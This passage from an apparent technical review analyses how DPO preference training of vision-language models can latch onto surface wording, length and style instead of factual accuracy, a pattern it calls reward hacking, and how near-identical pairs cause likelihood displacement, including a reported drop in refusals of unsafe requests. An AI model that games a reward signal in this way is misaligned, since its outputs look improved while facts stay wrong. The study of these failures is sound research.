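If the chosen response is "The image depicts a red bus at a stop" and the rejected response is "There is a blue bus by the road", the colour belongs to $Y_p$. If chosen responses throughout the dataset tend to begin with "The image depicts", that opening belongs to $Y_s$. "At a stop" and "by the road" are both true, and if each phrase is as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones, the choice between them belongs to $Y_n$.

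Random variation favours neither side in the long run, but it makes the useful signal harder to find, so training needs more pairs. A shallow bias pushes the model in the same direction throughout training, and more pairs from the same source only reinforce it.

Fitting $Y_s$ is reward hacking because it raises the implicit reward of chosen responses without serving the goal. A VLM could learn to begin every description with "The image depicts" and still wrongly call the bus blue. As with length, held-out pairs from the same dataset would not reveal the problem.

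Yu and colleagues use the formula to explain how they collected their data but do not measure its three terms. $Y_p$ and $Y_s$ can also be hard to separate, since a longer description may contain padding or may cover more of the image.

### Accuracy and wording in a log-linear model

A simple mathematical model shows how a bias in the data becomes a bias in the trained model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, a text-only study, describe each response by core features, which determine its quality, and spurious features, which don't. The probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. The margin of a pair is then

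$$m = \beta\big(\tilde\theta_c^\top \Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s\big)$$

where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the differences in core and spurious features between the chosen and rejected response, and $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the reference model.

The weight on a spurious feature can grow for two reasons. The feature may be more common in chosen responses. It may also be correlated with a core feature and so help predict the label, as when more accurate descriptions also use rarer words. Both patterns come from the source of the data, so collecting more pairs from that source doesn't help.

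In an invented example, image descriptions have one core feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, smooth wording. The differences in accuracy, $\Delta_c$, and smoothness, $\Delta_s$, are each $+1$ if the chosen response has more of the feature than the rejected one and $-1$ if it has less. The chosen response is more accurate in 80 percent of the pairs (the other labels are wrong) and smoother in 90 percent, perhaps because a stronger model wrote most of the chosen responses. The two differences are independent. With $\beta$ absorbed into the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, the margin is $m = w_c\Delta_c + w_s\Delta_s$.

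The chosen response is more accurate and smoother in 72 percent of pairs, and less accurate and rougher in 2 percent. For these pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when $w_c + w_s = \log(72/2) \approx 3.58$. The chosen response is more accurate but rougher in 8 percent of pairs, and less accurate but smoother in 18 percent, which gives $w_c - w_s = \log(8/18) \approx -0.81$. Solving the two equations gives weights of $w_c \approx 1.39$ on accuracy and $w_s \approx 2.20$ on smoothness. The model has therefore learned to reward accuracy, but it rewards smooth wording more. When an accurate, plainly worded description is compared with a smooth, inaccurate one, the accurate description has a margin of $-0.81$, so the model ranks it lower. Training on ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would give the same weights.

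Moya and colleagues study a remedy that adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. Either response in a tie is equally likely to count as the winner. In the example, a tie would pair a smooth and a rough version of the same accurate description. With one tie for every ordinary pair, the best weights become about $w_c = 1.17$ and $w_s = 0.68$, so the accurate, plainly worded description now wins by a margin of about 0.49.

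A tie has no effect if the model already gives both versions the same implicit reward, so Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small text-only model. In one task, the safer of two responses was always the preferred one, and it usually contained more emojis in training but fewer at test time. The model ranked 59.3 percent of the test pairs correctly with 500 randomly selected ties and 68.4 percent with 500 large-margin ties. In a second task, recommending hotels, the figures were 74.6 and 92.1 percent. Because the researchers controlled the spurious features, these experiments are direct evidence that a model trained with DPO can learn surface differences, though only for a small model and partly artificial tasks.

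### Pairs from a single pair of models

In ordinary datasets, nobody inserts emojis on purpose, but the origin of the responses can have a similar effect. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined a cheap way to build text-only preference pairs. A large model writes every chosen response, and a smaller model, usually from the same family, writes every rejected one. Suppose that a surface feature, such as bold text, appears in a share $p_c$ of the large model's responses and $p_r$ of the small model's. If the models write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

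$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 70 percent of the large model's responses contain bold text and 20 percent of the small model's do, the classifier can be right 75 percent of the time from bold text alone, without any information about quality. The gap can be larger within one subject, such as mathematics, than across the whole dataset.

Curci and colleagues compared such pairs with an existing dataset in which many models wrote the responses and an AI judge ranked them. The prompts were the same. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, differed by about 27 percent in favour of the single-pair data, and margins were higher as well. Gains on seven benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding were much smaller:

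| Trained model | Many models, AI judge | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The figures are average changes in percentage points. For the last column, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance and took each chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. Mixing sources should help if surface cues were part of the problem, because no single habit of wording would then distinguish the chosen responses, and it did help three of the four models.

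On mathematics problems, a classifier using only eleven formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models. For another pair, where length was a weak predictor of which response was chosen, it ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83 percent of the time.

A rise in margins without matching gains is consistent with reward hacking, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The judged dataset contains different responses, some of which may be better examples to learn from. Curci and colleagues did not test whether removing the surface features restored performance, because the relevant features vary across subjects and nobody can list them in advance.

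### Length and style in vision-language datasets

Preference pairs for VLMs often have a similar structure, with different authors for chosen and rejected text. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, measured how far the two responses differ in four earlier datasets and in their own, VaPR. They counted the word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and compared lengths in tokens:

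| Dataset | Average word edits | Average length gap (tokens) | Pairs with longer rejected response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 59% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55% |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 62% |
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79% |

These numbers combine shallow bias with random variation. An edit distance of 62 words means the texts differ a lot, but a model can exploit a difference only if it separates chosen from rejected responses in the same way across many pairs. RLAIF-V has more edits than POVID, yet response length predicts the label less well in RLAIF-V.

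Length is the easiest surface difference to measure. Suppose the chosen response is "A red bus is at the stop" and the rejected response is "A blue bus is at the stop, waiting for passengers". A VLM can widen the margin by becoming more likely to end its sentence after "stop", whatever colour it gives the bus.

The best-known study of this problem is *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper on text-only models by Park, Rafailov and colleagues. Wadhawan and colleagues cite it as finding that DPO exploits differences in length, and Moya and colleagues list it among methods that penalise or normalise length in the training objective. Length normalisation divides each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a 40-token response would normally gain twice as much reward as a 20-token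 one, but after division both gain the same amount.

Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised loss throughout. Length normalisation doesn't remove every length cue, since the model can still learn when to stop, and it has no effect on formatting or vocabulary. In their Qwen3 and Gemma2 data, the chosen response was longer in over 80 percent of pairs. In their OLMo 2 data, the chosen and rejected responses had almost the same typical length, but training on these pairs still gave smaller average gains than training on the judged dataset. In earlier summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a length penalty did not stop over-optimisation, which also suggests that length is only part of the problem.

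For VLMs, the length bias may instead favour shorter responses. In all five datasets in the table, the rejected response is more often the longer one, so a VLM that exploited length would write less. This form of reward hacking could look like an improvement on benchmarks such as CHAIR, which tend to favour short descriptions.

VaPR's 79 percent is less worrying than it looks, because where the rejected response is longer, the average difference is only one token. The 79 percent also probably includes pairs of equal length, since VaPR must have many such pairs and the published shares don't count them separately.

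### Human corrections in RLHF-V

If surface differences are the problem, making the paired responses identical except for the facts should remedy it. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues collected answers to about 1,400 prompts from Muffin, a VLM with a 13-billion-parameter language model, and had people correct the hallucinated segments. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The rest of each answer stayed the same, which removes most of the shallow bias and random variation. A small difference in source remains because people wrote the corrections to Muffin's text.

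Yu and colleagues also changed the loss so that the corrected segments count for more. In place of the log-probability of a response, they use a weighted average over its tokens:

$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ keeps longer responses from scoring higher just because they are longer. The weight $\gamma$ was 5. If an annotator changes only the colour in "A red bus is at the stop" and each word is one token, "red" has a weight of $5/11$ (about 45 percent) instead of $1/7$ (about 14 percent).

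The table gives results for the 146 human-marked samples mentioned earlier, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues call MHumanEval. Each figure is the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination of that kind. VQAv2 is a dataset of short, human-written answers to questions about images. LLaVA-RLHF is the RLHF model that Sun and colleagues trained with their 10,000 comparisons.

| Model | Objects | Position | Number | Any kind |
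|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Muffin (base model) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 37.7 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 72.6 |
| Muffin tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The paper's headline reduction of 34.8 percent is the relative fall in the rate of object hallucinations, from 33.6 to 21.9. The rate for hallucinations of any kind fell by about 26 percent, from 74.7 to 55.5. RLHF-V also did better than LLaVA-RLHF with far fewer preference pairs, but the two have different base models and training methods, so the gap can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

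Helpfulness changed less consistently. RLHF-V's answers on MMHal-Bench were more informative than Muffin's (40.0 versus 33.4). On LLaVA Bench, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF-V scored higher than Muffin for conversation but lower for detailed description (75.3 versus 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 versus 97.7).

None of the ablations isolates the effect of removing surface differences. Tuning on VQAv2 without preference pairs accounted for half of the overall improvement (9.6 of 19.2 points) but did not improve the result for objects. Replacing the weighted loss with ordinary DPO raised the overall rate by 2 points, or about three answers out of 146. A third ablation concerned image cropping during training.

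Yu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect when they replaced their corrections with 2,200 ranked comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. They found that 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as roughly ten times as many rankings. The ranked pairs contain many more surface differences, but they also differ from the corrections in who wrote the responses, how clear the labels are and how many errors each pair contains. For a cleaner test, researchers could keep the corrected facts and have a language model paraphrase every chosen response in the same style. If a vision-language model trained on these pairs hallucinated more, the wording would be responsible.

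### Rewriting both responses in one style

Zhao and colleagues did vary style in a VLM. In their method, hallucination-aware DPO (HA-DPO), GPT-4's corrections leave the chosen responses partly in GPT-4's style and the rejected ones in the VLM's. The log-likelihood distributions of the two groups were clearly different. They then had GPT-4 rewrite each response three times without changing the content, and the distributions largely overlapped.

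They trained MiniGPT-4, an early VLM, with and without style control and measured repetition in its descriptions as the number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number. A low value means a lot of repetition. The value was 98.0 percent before training. At $\beta = 0.1$, it fell to 25.9 percent without style control and 90.0 percent with it. At $\beta = 1$, it was 91.8 percent without style control and 95.4 percent with it, so a strong penalty prevented most of the increase in repetition.

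This is good evidence that a difference in style can destabilise VLM training, but weaker evidence that the model learned style instead of fact. A model that had learned to imitate GPT-4 would write like GPT-4, but this one repeated the same word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable gradients and do not report hallucination rates for the model trained without style control. Rewriting also multiplied the number of descriptions, so the two runs may have differed in more than style.

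Style control did not greatly improve descriptions either. The share of hallucinated sentences, as judged by GPT-4 from human annotations, fell from 47.3 to 44.4 percent for MiniGPT-4, from 51.2 to 49.1 percent for InstructBLIP and from 36.7 to 34.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5. The fall might have been larger if wording had been the main obstacle. The final HA-DPO pairs still differ by 49 word edits on average, but much of this may be random variation because GPT-4 wrote both sides.

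### VaPR's matched pairs

Wadhawan and colleagues kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in style and length by editing one to make the other. They took the chosen responses from LLaVA-665K, an existing set of training questions and answers. GPT-4o made the rejected responses by introducing errors suited to the question, for example changing "four planes" to "six planes". They also gave GPT-4o a regularly updated list of colours and numbers that it had used too often. Without this list, "teal" might have appeared so often in rejected responses that a VLM could learn to avoid the word.

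The result was 30,000 pairs in ten categories, including colour, counting, spatial relations and captions. Human annotators checked 500 of these and judged that 97 percent contained a suitable error. Wadhawan and colleagues then trained six models with DPO: LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B) and Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B).

Across ten benchmarks, the average relative gain was 6.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0 percent for Qwen2-VL and 1.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is about 2.3 points per benchmark, and half of it comes from a single test of open-ended answers graded by GPT-4, where the score rose from 64.8 to 76.2. Scores on POPE, the one standard hallucination benchmark among the ten, changed little, falling from 85.9 to 85.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and rising from 86.5 to 88.3 for Qwen2-VL-2B. None of the benchmarks counts hallucinations in long descriptions.

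The gains depended on the rejected responses. When Wadhawan and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the chosen responses alone, most scores fell, so repeated training on good answers does not by itself explain the improvement.

Wadhawan and colleagues also compared VaPR with POVID, in which GPT-4V writes the rejected responses. Reward accuracy quickly reached 100 percent with POVID but rose slowly with VaPR. POVID's rejected responses were also less probable under the reference model. They suggest that the model was using length and style to tell the responses apart. This is plausible given the table above, but obvious factual errors would also make pairs easy to rank. VaPR models scored 4 to 6 percent higher on average than models trained on POVID or on SIMA, a dataset of a VLM's own outputs. However, the datasets differ in their questions and errors as well as their wording.

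The pairs in a version of VaPR made with an open model, Qwen3-32B, were slightly less well matched, with an average of 10 word edits and a length gap of 6 tokens. Models trained on it performed 99 percent as well as models trained on the same number of GPT-4o pairs. Small surface differences therefore seem to do little harm, though neither dataset contains large ones.

Training also changed how the models answered yes/no questions. On NaturalBench, which pairs similar images that require different answers to the same question, the original models said "yes" too often. After training on VaPR, they shifted towards answering "no" more often than "yes", most clearly LLaVA-1.5-13B. Its score also rose from 14.9 to 18.2, so it was not just saying "no" more often. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning, but they had also balanced "yes" and "no" among the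 correct answers to such questions, which could reduce the bias by itself.

HA-DPO had a similar effect on MiniGPT-4, which originally answered "yes" to 98.7 percent of POPE's random questions. After training, it answered "yes" to 42.2 percent, and its accuracy rose from 51.1 to 86.1 percent. Much of that 35-point gain came from no longer answering "yes" to almost every question. The gain was also far larger than the 2.9-point fall in hallucinated sentences.

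### Whether a VLM exploited wording

Researchers could test whether a VLM has learned wording instead of fact by rewriting accurate descriptions of new images in the style of the rejected responses and checking whether the descriptions' implicit reward falls. They could also reverse the link between style and accuracy at test time, as Moya and colleagues did with emojis. Neither test appears in the RLHF-V, HA-DPO or VaPR papers.

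The direct evidence that DPO exploits surface differences comes from text-only models. Among the VLM studies, HA-DPO comes closest to providing such evidence, since it varied style and observed a large effect, but the effect was repetition. VaPR's comparison with POVID is suggestive because reward accuracy rose so quickly on the less well-matched data. RLHF-V shows only that corrected pairs work better than ranked ones. DPO could well exploit surface differences in VLMs too, because the loss is the same and different authors often write the two responses in a pair, but these studies don't show how much hallucination this causes.

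The results with SIMA are also hard to explain on this view. SIMA's chosen and rejected responses are often nearly identical, so models have few differences in wording to exploit, yet reward accuracy stayed around 50 percent and the trained models did worse than those trained on VaPR. About 20 percent of the SIMA pairs are exact duplicates, which provide no training signal, but near-identical responses may also cause training to suppress correct text.

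## The view that near-identical responses make training suppress correct text

When two responses differ in only one detail, the model has few other differences in wording to exploit, but almost all of the rejected response is correct. DPO lowers the probability of that correct text along with the error. A model can then learn to rank the pair correctly while the correct description becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen responses below its starting value.

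Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must gain whatever the chosen and rejected ones lose. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on displacement and describes it as a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero, which is more extreme than the definition requires.

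### How the correct colour can become less likely

Suppose the chosen response is "A red bus is at the stop" and the rejected response is "A blue bus is at the stop". After "A", the reference model gives "red" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.3 and all other words together 0.2. The table compares two possible results of training at $\beta = 0.1$, if no other probabilities change.

| | "red" | "blue" | Other words | Margin | Loss |
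|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| "Red" becomes more likely | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.128 | 0.631 |
| "Red" becomes less likely | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.289 | 0.559 |

The loss is lower when "red" falls to 0.3 because "blue" falls much further, to a thirtieth of its original probability. The margin depends on ratios, so halving the probability of "blue" raises it as much as doubling that of "red". But "red" can double only once before it reaches 1, which would add 0.07 to the margin, while "blue" can be halved repeatedly.

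The description may still be true if most of the 0.69 goes to "large" or "double-decker", but if most of it goes to "green", the model names the wrong colour more often than it did before training.

Training won't necessarily reach a set of probabilities just because the loss is low there. Suppose the model had a separate, freely adjustable score for each word. A small DPO step would raise the score of "red" by some amount $\varepsilon$ and lower that of "blue" by the same amount. The log-probability of "red" would rise by $0.8\varepsilon$, that of "blue" would fall by $1.2\varepsilon$, and those of the other words would fall by $0.2\varepsilon$. Razin and colleagues prove that a single-word chosen response never becomes less likely when training changes only the model's last layer. Displacement therefore needs parameters that affect several words or contexts at once, as most parameters in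 a language model do.

### Before, at and after the changed word

For two responses that differ only at position $m$, the log-ratio in the DPO loss splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(\text{red} \mid x, \text{A})}{\pi(\text{blue} \mid x, \text{A})} + \sum_{t>m} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

The terms for the shared "A" cancel, while those for "bus is at the stop" remain because the preceding colour differs. DPO raises the probability of "bus" after "A red" and lowers it after "A blue".

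The strength of each push on a word's score is proportional to one minus the word's probability. If "bus" has a probability of 0.8 after "A red" and 0.6 after "A blue", the upward push has a strength of 0.2 and the downward push 0.4. Suppose the two contexts are so similar that any change to the scores affects both equally. The net push is then downward, and "bus" becomes less likely even after "A red". If there is only one alternative to "bus", its log-probability after "A red" falls by $0.08\varepsilon$ in the same small step that raised the log-probability of "red" by $0.8\varepsilon$. Ten later words like this would cancel the gain on "red", and more than ten would make the correct sentence less likely overall.

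Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive this pattern for a simplified text-only model. They assume that each shared later word is more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one, and that all its alternatives are less likely. One DPO step leaves the log-probability of the text before the changed word roughly unchanged, raises it at that word and lowers it at every later word, so a longer shared ending reduces the chosen response's log-probability more.

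Their assumption may not hold for hallucinations that come from the language prior. For a photograph of a blue banana, the word "banana" is probably more likely after the false "yellow" than after the correct "blue". In that case, by the same calculation, training makes the later text more likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested this prediction by training the smallest GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of tweets, with the true label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. The probability of the chosen response rose only when the answer was a single word, such as "Positive". It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". This is direct evidence that identical text after an error can cause displacement, though the model was very small and the task was easy.

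The same paper gives a general condition. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current margin. The chosen response becomes less likely if $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions, and the rejected one must also be longer. With lengths of 1 and 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the inner product is 1.2, so the chosen log-probability falls by $0.2C$ and the rejected one by $1.05C$. If both lengths were 1, the chosen log-probability could not fall, however similar the gradients. Yuan and colleagues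 report that the rejected gradient is often the longer one in practice. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely, including the wrong one.

### DPO-Positive

The assumption about shared later words comes from *Smaug*, a 2024 paper by Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues on text-only models. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal's team saw chosen responses become less likely under DPO when the edit distance within pairs was small. Their remedy, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty inside the loss:

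$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, and grows as the response becomes less likely than that. The positive number $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the bus example with $\lambda = 1$, the outcome with "red" at 0.6 keeps its loss of 0.631. The outcome with "red" at 0.3 gets a penalty of $\log(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.51$, which raises its loss from 0.559 to about 0.81. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.32 reverses the order of the two losses.

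In the gradient condition, the penalty multiplies the weight on the chosen response by $1 + \lambda/\beta$ whenever that response is below its starting probability. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall under DPO, but the chosen response's probability rose steadily under DPOP and three other losses with an explicit term for that response. For VLMs, mDPO has an anchor term with the same purpose. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this term as penalising the chosen response when its implicit reward is below a threshold, typically zero.

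DPOP protects the chosen response but does not control which other responses gain the probability that the rejected one loses. If "red" stays at 0.5 and "blue" drops to 0.001, there is no penalty and the loss is only 0.448, even though all the probability lost by "blue" may have moved to words such as "green".

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues found that displacement doesn't require long shared passages. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, and each answer was a single word. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

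| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
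| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

A large fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but it answered instead with tokens such as "yes", which differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. The damage was worse when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Results were similar with IPO and without the initial fine-tuning.

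Their explanation concerns the vectors a language model uses to compute word scores. Before each token, the network produces a hidden embedding, a vector that represents the text so far (and, in a VLM, the image). Each word has an output vector, $W$, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{\text{red}} - W_{\text{blue}}$. If the two output vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third word's score more than that of "red".

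In an invented two-dimensional example, the output vectors are $(2, 1)$ for "red", $(2, -1)$ for "blue" and $(0, 5)$ for "green", the only other word. The difference between "red" and "blue" is $(0, 2)$. A small step of $\varepsilon$ times this difference raises the score of "red" by $2\varepsilon$, lowers that of "blue" by $2\varepsilon$ and raises that of "green" by $10\varepsilon$. If the probabilities start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the log-probability of "red" falls by $0.4\varepsilon$ and that of "blue" by $4.4\varepsilon$, while that of "green" rises by $7.6\varepsilon$. Movement of this kind leads from the reference model to the outcome with "red" at 0.3. In a full model, training also changes the output vectors, which can offset some of the effect.

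Other pairs in the dataset can further lower the probability of the chosen response. For one-word responses, Razin and colleagues show that a chosen word tends to lose probability if the same word is the rejected answer to another prompt with a similar hidden embedding. Image data contain many such conflicts, since "red" can be right for one photograph and wrong for another. A VLM that distinguishes the two photographs well should be less affected, because their hidden embeddings would differ more.

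Probability can also spread to paraphrases. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a text pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, and suggests this as a possible cause of displacement. This is harmless if the paraphrases are accurate. Razin and colleagues consider it difficult to predict which responses will gain probability when responses are long.

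### Similarity inside the model

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings of each response and compare the sums. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2, \qquad S_w = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<t}}$$

where $h_{x,\,y_{w,<t}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the chosen response. $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means that training is more likely to lower the chosen response's probability. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training.

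They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a text-only preference dataset, by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained models on each group separately. The average log-probability of the chosen responses rose for the lowest-scoring group and fell more for groups with higher scores. The order was the same for every model.

Edit distance did not predict displacement in this test, and the chosen responses became more likely in most groups ranked by it. This limits how far the results from *Smaug* apply to ordinary data but doesn't contradict them, because a natural dataset contains few pairs that differ in a single word. CHES also measures something other than shared wording, since two identical responses score exactly zero. The highest-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response, which makes $S_l$ larger. Minimally edited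 pairs of equal length should score close to zero, so CHES does not rank them as especially dangerous.

When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, the models refused less often. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. In over 70 percent of pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the share of training prompts that the model refused fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar falls on new prompts. Probability had shifted from the chosen refusals to answers that complied with the request.

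When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a term to the loss that favours chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The filter has to discard most of the data, because the drop returned when they kept more than 15 percent of the pairs. Filtering also reduces the amount of training, which could explain a smaller drop in refusals but not an increase.

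### Weaker pressure on the rejected response

DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response loses probability, while DPO-Shift reduces the downward push on the rejected one. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{shift}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

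The chosen response now gains probability if $f\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. In the numerical example with an inner product of 1.2, this requires $f$ below 0.83. At $f = 0.95$, the chosen log-probability still falls, but by $0.14C$ instead of $0.2C$. Training can also still reduce the loss by making the correct word less likely. In the bus example, the loss is lower with "red" at 0.3 than at 0.6 unless $f$ is below about 0.30.

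Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on two text-only models, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B. Lowering $f$ made chosen responses more likely but reduced reward accuracy. At $f = 0.95$, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.475, compared with 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so that mean was about 0.22 with DPO-Shift and 0.05 with DPO.

This large difference did not produce better answers on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o graded out of 10. At $f = 0.95$, Llama scored 6.444 against 6.513 with DPO, and Qwen scored 6.875 with both methods. Llama did better at $f = 0.9$ (6.738), and Qwen reached 7.044 when $f$ rose gradually during training, but these are the best of 16 settings, and most of the others did not beat DPO. In a separate comparison that gave the judge the dataset's reference answer, DPO-Shift with $f$ near 1 won more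 consistently, but that test favours models that stay close to the chosen responses.

Pushing down the rejected response too hard can damage the model. At $f = 1.05$, where the push is 5 percent stronger than in DPO, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

### ACPO and its reported collapse

The most detailed claim about displacement in VLMs comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*. They argue that the two responses in a pair often share correct words about the image, and that DPO lowers the probability of these words until the model relies on its language prior. They call this "Visual Anchor Collapse". Their method, asymmetric constrained preference optimisation (ACPO), uses a factor like that of DPO-Shift but recalculates it during training:

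$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat\alpha\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\hat\alpha = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \delta(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clamp keeps $\hat\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and training treats it as a constant in the gradient. The term $\delta(|y_w| + |y_l|)$ is a target margin that grows with the responses' combined length. With $\delta = 0.1$ and two responses of 50 tokens each, the target is 10. If the implicit rewards are 1 and $-4$, the margin is below the target and $\hat\alpha$ is at its maximum of 1. If the rewards are 6 and $-8$, the margin is 14 and $\hat\alpha = (6-10)/(-8) = 0.5$, which halves the push on the rejected response. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues kept $\hat\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95, so the push never disappeared.

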